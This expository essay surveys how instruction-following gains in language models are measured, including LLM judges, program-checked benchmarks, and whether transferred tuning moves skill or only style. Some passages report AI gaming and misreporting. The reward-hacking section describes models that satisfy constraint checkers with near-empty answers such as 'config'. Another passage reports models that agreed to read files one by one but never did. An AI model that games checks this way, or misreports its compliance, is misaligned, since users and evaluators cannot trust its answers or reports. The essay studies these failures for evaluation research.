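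The leakage score measures how much teacher models favor their own students when acting as judges. For each of the two students in a pair, it takes the percentage by which the student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under both teachers. The two percentages are then averaged. For example, the score is 18% if each student wins 59% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 41% when the other teacher does. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the score was about 18% to 20% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini and for Llama paired with Gemini, but only 1% to 2% for GPT-4o paired with Llama, perhaps because those two have similar preferences. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and in further tests the smallest students benefited most.

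AlpacaEval's developers considered this a minor problem because training on the judge's outputs didn't seem to affect win rates much. Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it changes only the teacher and keeps the prompts and base model the same. Wu and colleagues trained their delta model on answers written by GPT-4 and also used GPT-4 as the judge, so some of their gain may come from this bias. Li and colleagues trained whole models rather than add-ons, so we can't use their figures to correct for it. The simplest precaution is to repeat the judging with a model from a family that wasn't used to produce the training data.

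Deliberate cheating can distort scores far more than any of these biases. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A transfer experiment is very unlikely to produce such an answer by accident, but the result means that a high win rate alone doesn't prove the answers are useful, and that someone should read a sample of them.

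### Judging one requirement at a time

A win rate doesn't show which part of an instruction a model failed to follow. Newer benchmarks increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements that the judge checks against a single answer. Suppose a user asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the model's second sentence contains "a lone tree". The answer meets the requirements on number and grammar but not the one on spelling. It scores two out of three if the benchmark counts requirements, and zero if it counts only instructions followed in full.

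Rubric scores don't depend on a baseline, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. Rubrics also replace the vague question of which answer is better with several narrower ones, but in tests published in 2026, judges still often got these wrong.

That example comes from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which contains 141 instructions with 653 requirements. Human annotators marked 555 of the requirements as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with them on 85.8% of requirements, only slightly more than the 85.0% a judge would have scored by marking every requirement as met. Eight of the eleven judge set-ups in the study scored below 85.0%.

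Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, however rare. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.31. The judges tested scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest, so they do detect some failures. They were weakest on partial success, which they marked "yes" more often than "partial". This matters for transfer because a transferred change may well be weaker than the original. A model that keeps a formal tone for half its answer could get full credit for tone.

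The judges were not always consistent either. Lee and colleagues put the same question to each judge five times with random sampling on. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 3% of requirements, GPT-5.2 on 9% and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Even with sampling off, rearranging the judge's prompt changed between 3% and 11% of verdicts. Letting the judges reason before answering improved macro-F1 for every model tested both ways, but Haiku's rate of changed verdicts rose from 3% to 14%.

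In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) concentrate on difficult cases. They took real answers from a range of models and discarded the requirements on which four judges immediately agreed. Of the 3,486 that remained, they classed 1,452 as hard because the four judges still disagreed after considering each requirement separately. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84% on the easier cases and 56% on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Small open models did poorly even on the easier cases; Llama 3.1 8B scored about 64%.

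OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard cases, with 85%. But Pan and colleagues used o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to settle the correct labels for those cases, which gives o3 an advantage. People checked a sample of the labels and found only 85% of them correct. The exact scores on hard cases are therefore somewhat uncertain, though label errors alone can't explain the gap of almost 30 points between GPT-4o and o3.

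Many benchmarks give the judge the whole checklist at once to save money. Pan and colleagues also found that making a separate request for each requirement raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 82%, with reasoning in both cases. Judges also agreed more. Under the cheapest method, GPT-5.1 scored one set of answers at 55% and GPT-4o scored it at 80%. With separate requests and reasoning, three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which is still a large difference for identical text.

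*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such disagreements affect a comparison of models. Three judges marked answers from 14 models on 1,471 tasks, most of them conversations. A typical model's score varied by 7 points depending on the judge, yet the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. On individual requirements, two judges agreed about 95% of the time, but much of that agreement would happen by chance because around 90% of requirements passed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.53 to 0.64.

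Small disagreements between judges about individual requirements become large disagreements about tasks, because a task counts as passed only if the answer meets every requirement. With seven requirements per task, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of the requirements an answer meets would fail a perfect model on 13% of tasks. Xu and colleagues also gave their judges the whole checklist at once, which Pan and colleagues found less accurate, so judging each requirement in a separate request might have reduced the differences. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing models only under the same judge and checking format requirements with programs, which always give the same verdict.

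### What a judged gain shows about a transfer

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports a byte-level experiment in which transferring instruction tuning from a pair of 1B models raised the length-controlled win rate of untuned Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 0.9% to 33.5%. Judge bias could not plausibly produce a jump that large if the model's behaviour had not changed. The model had clearly begun to write the kind of answer that a judge accepts as a reply to the user.

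But the tuned 1B model also scored 33.5% by itself, so the paper's claim that the combination consistently outperforms the small expert doesn't hold on this test. The larger model did help on other benchmarks. The combination solved 76.6% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 51.9% for the 1B model alone, and scored 24 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The judge's score didn't reflect these gains, perhaps because it depends heavily on the style of the answers, which came from the small model.

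A win rate is better evidence that a model has learned to answer like an assistant than that its answers are correct. For example, the 1B model's win rate of 33.5% is higher than the 30.2% that Dubois and colleagues report for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge settings may differ between the two papers, but it would be hard to argue that the 1B model is the more capable assistant.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, as long as the same judge scores the untouched, transferred and directly tuned models against the same baseline. Xu and colleagues' stable rankings suggest that another judge would usually rank the three models in the same order if the differences are large. A judge's bias towards its own writing also matters less when comparing the transferred and directly tuned models, if both learned from the same data, but it could still inflate either model's gain over the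 untouched one.

The share of the gap recovered is less trustworthy, because it depends on the baseline even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the model terms in the regression, against an easy baseline, are −2 for the untouched model, 0 for the transferred model and 2 for the directly tuned one. Ignoring length and instruction effects, their win rates are 12%, 50% and 88%, so the transfer recovers half the gap. A baseline that is stronger by 3 lowers all three terms by 3. The win rates become 0.7%, 4.7% and 26.9%, and the same transfer recovers only 16% of the gap.

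An evaluator can avoid this by making the directly tuned model the baseline. A transferred model that matched it would score 50%, and the one in this example would score 12%. The fitted regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard without further judging, but comparing their answers directly gives better evidence, if the budget allows it.

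## Scoring instruction following with programs

A program can check some requirements without a judge. If a user asks for fewer than 100 words, the program can count them with almost no compute and get the same result every time. Benchmarks built on such verifiable constraints avoid a judge's bias towards long answers or familiar styles. But they check only the constraints, and a model can meet those without doing the rest of what the user asked.

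### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known of these benchmarks. Each of its 541 prompts adds one or more constraints to an ordinary request. The 25 types of constraint include using a keyword a set number of times, avoiding commas, and ending with an exact phrase. Some constraints are very easy to meet. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and allows up to 486 words, so almost any short answer meets the limit.

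Strict checking tests the answer as written. Loose checking also tests seven edited versions, made by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold text, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows an answer to pass if its only fault is an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". It can also pass an answer that should fail. For example, a 110-word answer breaks a 100-word limit but passes once a 15-word first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score only to supplement the strict one.

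Both kinds of checking give a score per instruction (the share of constraints met) and a score per prompt (the share of prompts where the answer met every constraint). Suppose a prompt has three constraints and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so this estimate is slightly low. Xu and colleagues found that models passed three-constraint tasks on ComplexIF, a newer benchmark, about 6 percentage points more often than independence would predict.

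The choice of score also affects the share of the gap recovered. If the untouched, transferred and directly tuned models meet 70%, 80% and 90% of constraints, the transfer has recovered half the gap. If each prompt has three independent constraints, the models meet all three on 34%, 51% and 73% of prompts, and by this score the same transfer has recovered 44% of the gap.

The term "IFEval score" can refer to different metrics in different papers. GPT-4's original results range from 76.9% (strict, per prompt) to 85.4% (loose, per instruction) for the same answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which translates the prompts into Finnish, reports only strict accuracy. It also leaves out the 31 prompts that require an answer in a language other than English, because its model handles only English and Finnish. The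 same exclusion makes sense for a receiving model with similar limits, since instruction tuning can't be expected to supply a missing language. Even with all 541 prompts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

### Familiar constraints and new ones

Many developers now generate training data from IFEval's constraint types, and some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80%. A high score may therefore reflect training on these 25 types rather than an ability to follow unfamiliar constraints.

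Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to test for this (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The first four rows of the table are their results, in per cent. The last two rows are from Li, Sun and colleagues (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). They tested on only 108 IFEval prompts because they trained on the rest.

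| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised tuning only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 82.4 | 28.9 | 53.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, with extra training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base, trained only on constraints | 87.8 | 53.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.2 | 26.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 22.5 | 58.1 |

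The drop doesn't measure overfitting alone, because many of the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues provide better evidence with training experiments that changed only the numbers in the constraints. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the range used in the test. If the models had learned to count sentences, the training range should have mattered much less.

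But some of the skill carries over to new constraints. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five broad kinds of constraint, using both programs and a judge to check the answers. The model's scores rose on most IFEval constraint types, including some absent from the training. When Li and colleagues trained on IFEval's constraints, Qwen gained 20 points on IFEval and 6 on IFBench, while Llama gained 7 and 14.

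A transferred model's IFEval gain is therefore ambiguous without an IFBench score. This applies to the diff vectors of Lin and colleagues, whose gain in instruction following was measured on IFEval.

### Harder tests in 2026

The program-checked half of ComplexIF has 1,245 conversations with four to ten user turns. The user states one to three IFBench constraints during the conversation, and the final answer must meet all of them. The best of the 14 models Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 48.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.5%, and the average was 25.1%. These scores are far below the near-perfect ones that leading models get on IFEval, though newer models will probably do better.

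Meeting several constraints at once seems to be harder than remembering them. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Neither conversation length nor how early the user stated a constraint had a detectable effect. Some failures are very small. In one task, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

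In the other half, judges apply rubrics to requirements such as keeping a persona. Models passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The comparison between proprietary and open models favors the proprietary ones, because they could reason before answering and most of the open ones could not. On the program-checked half, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's.

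LIFT-Bench, from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), also scores whether the model did the main task. Most of its 784 tasks ask for a document that follows an outline, with constraints on particular sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. Programs check the language and count the uses of "tournament", and a judge checks the content.

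Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest average score on these outlined documents, 0.96. Its score fell to 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole answer, even though there were far fewer constraints. Kimi K3's score fell less, from 0.95 to 0.84. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with ComplexIF's pass rates.

They are probably also too generous. Human annotators found that 78 of 305 sampled answers failed a content requirement, but the judge accepted 45 of them. The scoring formula also doesn't guarantee a score close to zero for an answer with correct formatting but no meaningful content, although Goldstein and colleagues write that such an answer would get one. The formula gives 10% of the weight to the outline and 90% to the average of all other constraints. If programs check half of those other constraints, an answer could fail every content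 requirement and still score 0.55.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The checking program usually tests the answer against the constraint but not against the request. If a user asks what a Python function does and adds that no word may appear more than five times, the one-word answer "config" passes. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports this answer from a model trained on such checks.

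Leading models can also satisfy the program with a poor answer. In reply to one IFBench request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The program gave this answer full marks, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00. Among the frontier models tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers.

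Some constraints make a loss of quality unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, where even the best answer would be a poor recipe. But a response that must include five numbers can still contain a full explanation.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score is just the share of constraints met, the model is not rewarded for answering the question. Meeting the constraints without answering is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage.

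Yoon and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning, and on Tülu 3 8B. They trained the models on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each, then tested them on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer dealt with the request. On average, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

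The answers also became shorter (from 485 tokens to 152 for the smallest model without reasoning), so a judge's preference for longer answers may explain part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, given answers like "config".

Their remedy, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | request, constraints) ∝ P(constraints met | answer, request) × P(answer | request)

The program's score stands in for the first factor on the right, but the usual reward has no term for the second. CALIF estimates the second factor using the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token that this model assigns to the new answer given only the request.

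Simply rewarding a high ℓ doesn't work, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 1.7B, answers grew to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets limits using two answers from the original model, one written with the constraints (which gives ℓ₀) and one without them (ℓ₁). If r is the share of constraints met, the reward is normally:

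- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

With this reward, the five set-ups averaged 34.6% on constraints and 4.59 on quality. CALIF prevented the damage to quality but kept only 43% of the gain in constraint following. The trade looks worthwhile because the CALIF models beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons on three rubric-based benchmarks, while the models trained on constraints alone beat them in 14.

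Goldstein and colleagues found the same problem in a separate experiment. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on constraints alone, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When the reward also covered content, answers stayed above 380 words. Adding content to the reward raised scores on two outside benchmarks by less than a point, so its main benefit outside LIFT-Bench was avoiding the harm caused by training on constraints alone.

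Wu and colleagues trained their delta model on GPT-4's answers, so its training did not reward passing a checker. The risk of meeting constraints at the expense of answer quality is greater when someone transfers a change from a published model that had reinforcement learning on constraints. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with reinforcement learning, which included constraint training, met more constraints but gave worse answers. A transfer could carry over both effects.

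Reporting a win rate and average answer length alongside IFEval would help expose this. The constraint-trained Qwen 2.5 7B base model in the table scored 87.8% on IFEval but won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The same kind of training raised Tülu 3 8B's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% but cut its win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%.

### What the answer doesn't show

A program can't check whether a story is funny or whether an assistant has admitted what it doesn't know, though a judge can try. Neither a program nor a judge can reliably determine from the answer alone whether a model followed a requested procedure, such as reading 50 files one at a time.

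*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested this using logs of models' tool calls. With the plainest wording of the task, none of six models read the files individually in any of 60 sessions, because they used a tool that processed the files in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but never followed it. Nine people judged compliance from the text of the sessions alone, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed instructions.

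The 0% result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, two models complied 100% of the time and two others at least 90%, but Llama 3.3 70B complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to 75%. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. An evaluator who transfers a change to a model that uses tools should still keep the logs and check them, because a model can write the same report whether or not it opened each file.

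### Testing a base model after a transfer

A benchmark distinguishes models best when they pass about half of its items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models the chance of passing an item as logistic(ability − difficulty). If an item is far too easy or too hard for two models, their chances of passing it are almost the same even when their abilities differ a lot.

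IFEval is therefore still a sensible first test for a 7B or 13B base model that has received a transferred change, even though it no longer separates the strongest models. IFBench is a useful second test, but many instruction-tuned models of this size score only 20% to 30%, which leaves little room between the scores of the untouched and directly tuned models. With only 300 prompts, the measured share of that gap that the transfer recovers could be mostly noise. ComplexIF's program-checked half is too hard, since even the fully trained Qwen3.5 4B passed only 14.8% of it. LIFT-Bench gives partial credit and scores content, so it suits weaker models better, provided they can write a long document.

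The evaluator must also fix the chat template, the text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A base model may never have learned one, and may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Pyatkin and colleagues used a special template for base models and gave each tuned model its own. If the untouched and transferred models get different templates, part of the measured gain may come from the template. Running the untouched model with both templates and reporting both scores would be safer. For a logit method, the evaluator should also state which template each of the combined models received.

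Stopping rules also affect scores. A base model that answers correctly but keeps writing can exceed a word limit or fail to end with the required phrase, and loose checking removes only one line from the end. The evaluator should use the same stop markers and maximum length for every model, and decide in advance how to score answers that reach that length before finishing.

Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token, can greatly change a score. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and always took the most likely token, the model got stuck in loops and used up its 32,768-token limit on 73% of tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, which add randomness and penalise repetition, this happened on only 2%. Random sampling makes scores vary between runs, so Yoon and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and reported the mean and spread. A transfer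 evaluation should do the same, and use the same temperature, other sampling settings and reasoning mode for the untouched, transferred and directly tuned models.

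## Whether a skill or only an answer style has moved

A base model asked for a soup recipe may write more requests for recipes, even if its training data contained thousands of soup recipes. An update that stops this will raise the model's scores on many tests without teaching it anything about soup. A higher score after a transfer may therefore mean that the receiving model has a new skill, or only that it now answers in a form that a judge or a program accepts.

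Some researchers think that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that instruction tuning only teaches it which style of answer to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces this "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the 2023 paper on LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 examples that was enough to turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. If the hypothesis is right, a transfer carries mostly style, and any skill that appears afterwards was already in the receiving model.

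### The case for style

The best-known evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models that are very weak by current standards. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that users had collected. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's own on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the training lowered the 7B model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15.

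The most heavily trained imitation model copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, this model also wrote a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model before imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself.

Natural Questions measures answer format as well as knowledge. It requires an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to write chatty paragraphs may lose points on facts it could state before. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the 13B model on 6,000 short questions and answers of the same type, its score rose to 27, but some of that gain may also come from format. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this test alone, because training on the general imitation data also didn't improve scores on MMLU or a programming benchmark.

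Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked whether tuning depends on what the instructions mean. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written definition. For a second model, they cut each definition down to a list of the allowed answers, or removed it if the task had no such list. The two models scored almost the same on new tasks. Training with examples that had the right format but wrong answers also worked about as well as training with correct ones, as long as each task had at most 50 training items.

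Picking at random from the allowed answers scored 42.6% on the classification tasks, compared with about 13% for the untuned model and 43% for a model tuned on one item per task. Tuning had raised the share of responses that were allowed answers from 27% to 97%, which is enough to explain nearly the whole gain. With 200 items per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so it had learned something beyond the format.

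Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with the requests left blank. In length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons against the same base model tuned on the full pairs, the answer-only model won 43.3% of the time and the original base model won 2.4%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model apparently already connected requests with suitable answers. It gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the model tuned on full pairs did (77.4%).

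Their last experiment needed no training at all. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's scores for the next token:

new logit = base model's logit + the rules' scores for that token

The first rule makes the text more likely to end as the answer gets longer. The second penalises tokens that have already appeared. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin mistaken refusals. With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them cut this to between 10% and 16%.

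This is a problem for transfer methods that add logits, because the rules have the same mathematical form as a delta model but contain no information about any request. The rules recovered 46% of the gap between the untouched and tuned models, while Wu and colleagues' trained delta model recovered 36% to 48% on three models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the share recovered depends on the judge's baseline. But the win rates alone don't show that the delta model learned much more than when to stop and which words to avoid. Running the three rules on the same models with the same judge would be an easy way to test whether it did.

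### Replies to the style account

Some of these results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca 7B, which was trained on 52,000 varied requests. Removing the definitions from the test tasks lowered its score by 9.6 points on tasks that required writing, but by only 3.4 on classification tasks. Alpaca was therefore using the content of the instructions, at least where the answer wasn't one of a few labels.

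Hewitt and colleagues' rule-based system still won only 24% of its comparisons. They print three sample answers from it and consider just one really good. Because judges respond strongly to style, the win rate may depend as much on the judge as on the system.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning's effect is style. They froze everything in a base model except its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, and trained that layer to reproduce the predictions of Llama 2 Chat. They counted whatever this recovered as superficial, because the earlier layers, which relate the words of the text to each other, stayed the same. Across the 7B and 13B models, the retrained layer recovered all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain on arithmetic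 word problems.

Their bakery example shows how a change of layout can improve arithmetic. The question asks for the total price of several dozen pastries of three kinds. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each purchase separately and correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but then gave the total as $894. Llama 2 Chat got the correct total, $694. A better score on GSM8K may therefore reflect only a change of style, because writing out the steps lets a model use arithmetic it could already do.

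It is debatable whether the output layer is the right place to draw the line. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict superficial changes to those a single layer can make, and propose a definition based on information instead:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program must include whatever the adaptation needs, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

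Some of these programs are very short. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%. One of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. A short program can be enough for a model to do a task fairly well, but doing it very well can take a much longer one. This helps explain why earlier critics of the hypothesis found that scores keep rising with more tuning data.

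For OLMo 3 7B, the shortest program found that reached the best score was longer for instruction following (about 25 million bits on IFEval) than for mathematics (about 5 million on GSM8K). Shorter programs may exist, so I wouldn't read much into the exact ratio, but these results don't support treating an IFEval gain as style and a GSM8K gain as skill by default.

### Diff vectors, benchmark by benchmark

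Lin and colleagues tested their transfer from Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, which makes it a useful test case. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH contains competition problems, ARC contains school science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1, untouched | With the 3.0 update | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gap recovered | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
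|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% | 31.5 |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% | 76.6 |
| ARC | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% | 81.1 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% | 28.8 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% | 64.9 |

Much of this looks like a transfer of style. The model follows formatting constraints as well as the directly tuned one, gains most of the available points on easy mathematics but only a third on hard mathematics, and gets slightly worse on general knowledge. Part of its gain on GPQA, which seems to contradict this, may come from stating a choice that the scoring program could find, since the untouched model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

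The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the Llama 3.0 update was weaker than Llama 3.1's own to begin with and lost little of its effect in transfer. Except on IFEval, the transferred model scored within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model that the update came from. On MATH, the update added 11.5 points to Llama 3.0 and 10.6 to Llama 3.1. On MMLU, it lowered both models' scores by just under two points. A weaker update also fits Cao and colleagues' remark that Llama 3.1 Instruct had more thorough post-training.

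The transfer in the opposite direction supports this reading. When Lin and colleagues added the 3.1 update to Llama 3.0, its MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7, far above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. All the models, including the untouched one, saw four worked solutions before each problem, so learning the format is unlikely to explain a 27-point gain. In the published version of the paper, Lin and colleagues also report a gain of 15.7 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench for the transfer from 3.0 to 3.1. A more confident tone can't explain that gain, because the programs have to run correctly.

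On GPQA, the transferred update recovered 114% of the gap in one direction and 39% in the other, so I hesitate to draw any conclusion from that benchmark. Also, because the two base models scored within two points of each other on every benchmark before tuning, the experiment can't show whether an update would give mathematical ability to a model that lacked it.

The OLMo experiments address that question more directly. Lin and colleagues took the update that turned the finished OLMo 2 7B base model into its Instruct version and added it to earlier checkpoints, including one from the end of general pretraining and another from the second stage, which adds selected web text and material on science and mathematics.

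| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint scoring near chance | 12.2 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| End of general pretraining | 15.7 | 68.3 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Partway through second stage | 16.1 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 82.8 |
| Finished model, directly tuned | 23.0 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 85.3 |

In the last three rows, the update added 53 to 56 points on IFEval and 16 to 19 on GSM8K. The final IFEval scores are close together because the base models started close together and gained similar amounts from the update. The final GSM8K scores differ by up to 45 points, and nearly all of that difference existed before the update. This is good evidence that the update supplied instruction following while pretraining supplied most of the mathematical ability. Even instruction following needed a competent base model, as the first row shows.

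The experiment in which Lin and colleagues tuned five checkpoints on mathematics also suggests that updates mostly draw out existing abilities. Adding the update from the end of general pretraining to a second-stage checkpoint raised its GSM8K score from 64.5% to 68.6%. Adding the second-stage checkpoint's update to the earlier checkpoint lowered its score from 24.4% to 22.6%, although tuning the earlier checkpoint directly raised its score to 60.4%. The distance between the two sets of weights is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the later update relied on mathematics that the earlier checkpoint had not yet learned, though the result doesn't prove this.

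### A small expert with a larger base model

Proxy-tuning separates the two contributions more clearly because the update comes from models too small to hold much knowledge. The table adds the untouched model's GSM8K and MMLU scores to the byte-level results from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untouched | 1B expert alone | Combined |
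|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat each of its parts by more than 21 points, with margins of error under three points. The baseline seems fair because the untouched model had five worked examples in its prompt and scored close to the 56.6% that Lin and colleagues measured. The expert's tendency to reason step by step and the larger model's better arithmetic would together explain the result.

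The MMLU baseline is much less convincing. Lin and colleagues got 66.8% from the same untouched model, also without examples and with reasoning before the answer, which is 39 points above the baseline and higher than the combined system's score. The untouched model evidently had the knowledge but did not produce answers in the form this test required. If we take Lin and colleagues' 72.9% for Llama 3.1 Instruct as the directly tuned score, the transfer recovered 70% of the gap from the original baseline and −120% from the 66.8% baseline.

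The comparison with the expert is still valid despite this problem. A model that scores 35.2% alone is unlikely to have supplied the knowledge behind a score of 59.5%, so the larger model probably supplied most of it. This is what proxy-tuning should achieve for someone who wants a useful assistant, but it isn't evidence that knowledge moved from one model to the other.

### Controls for style

A prompted base model is the easiest control to run, and it can score as high as a model that seemed to gain a skill through transfer. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple linear adjustment on the logits of Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, then applied it to Llama 2 13B. The larger model's score on arithmetic word problems rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. But the 13B model scored 17.7% without the adjustment when given URIAL, a fixed prompt that explains the task and includes a few sample answers. On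 truthfulness, the transfer scored slightly higher than the prompt, 55% to 50%. An evaluator should choose the prompt on separate questions and put as much effort into it as into tuning the transfer, since a careless prompt can make the transfer look better than it is.

For a logit method, the small expert should also be tested alone on every benchmark, because it can match the combined model on one benchmark and score far below it on another.

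Training an update on an unrelated task shows how much of a gain almost any tuning would have produced. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on 571 poems, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model on ordinary requests. Tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems gave a win rate of 23.7%. That model answered most questions normally, except that it tended to finish with four hash signs and a number, as GSM8K solutions do. Tuning on chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the untuned model, because almost every answer was another chess game.

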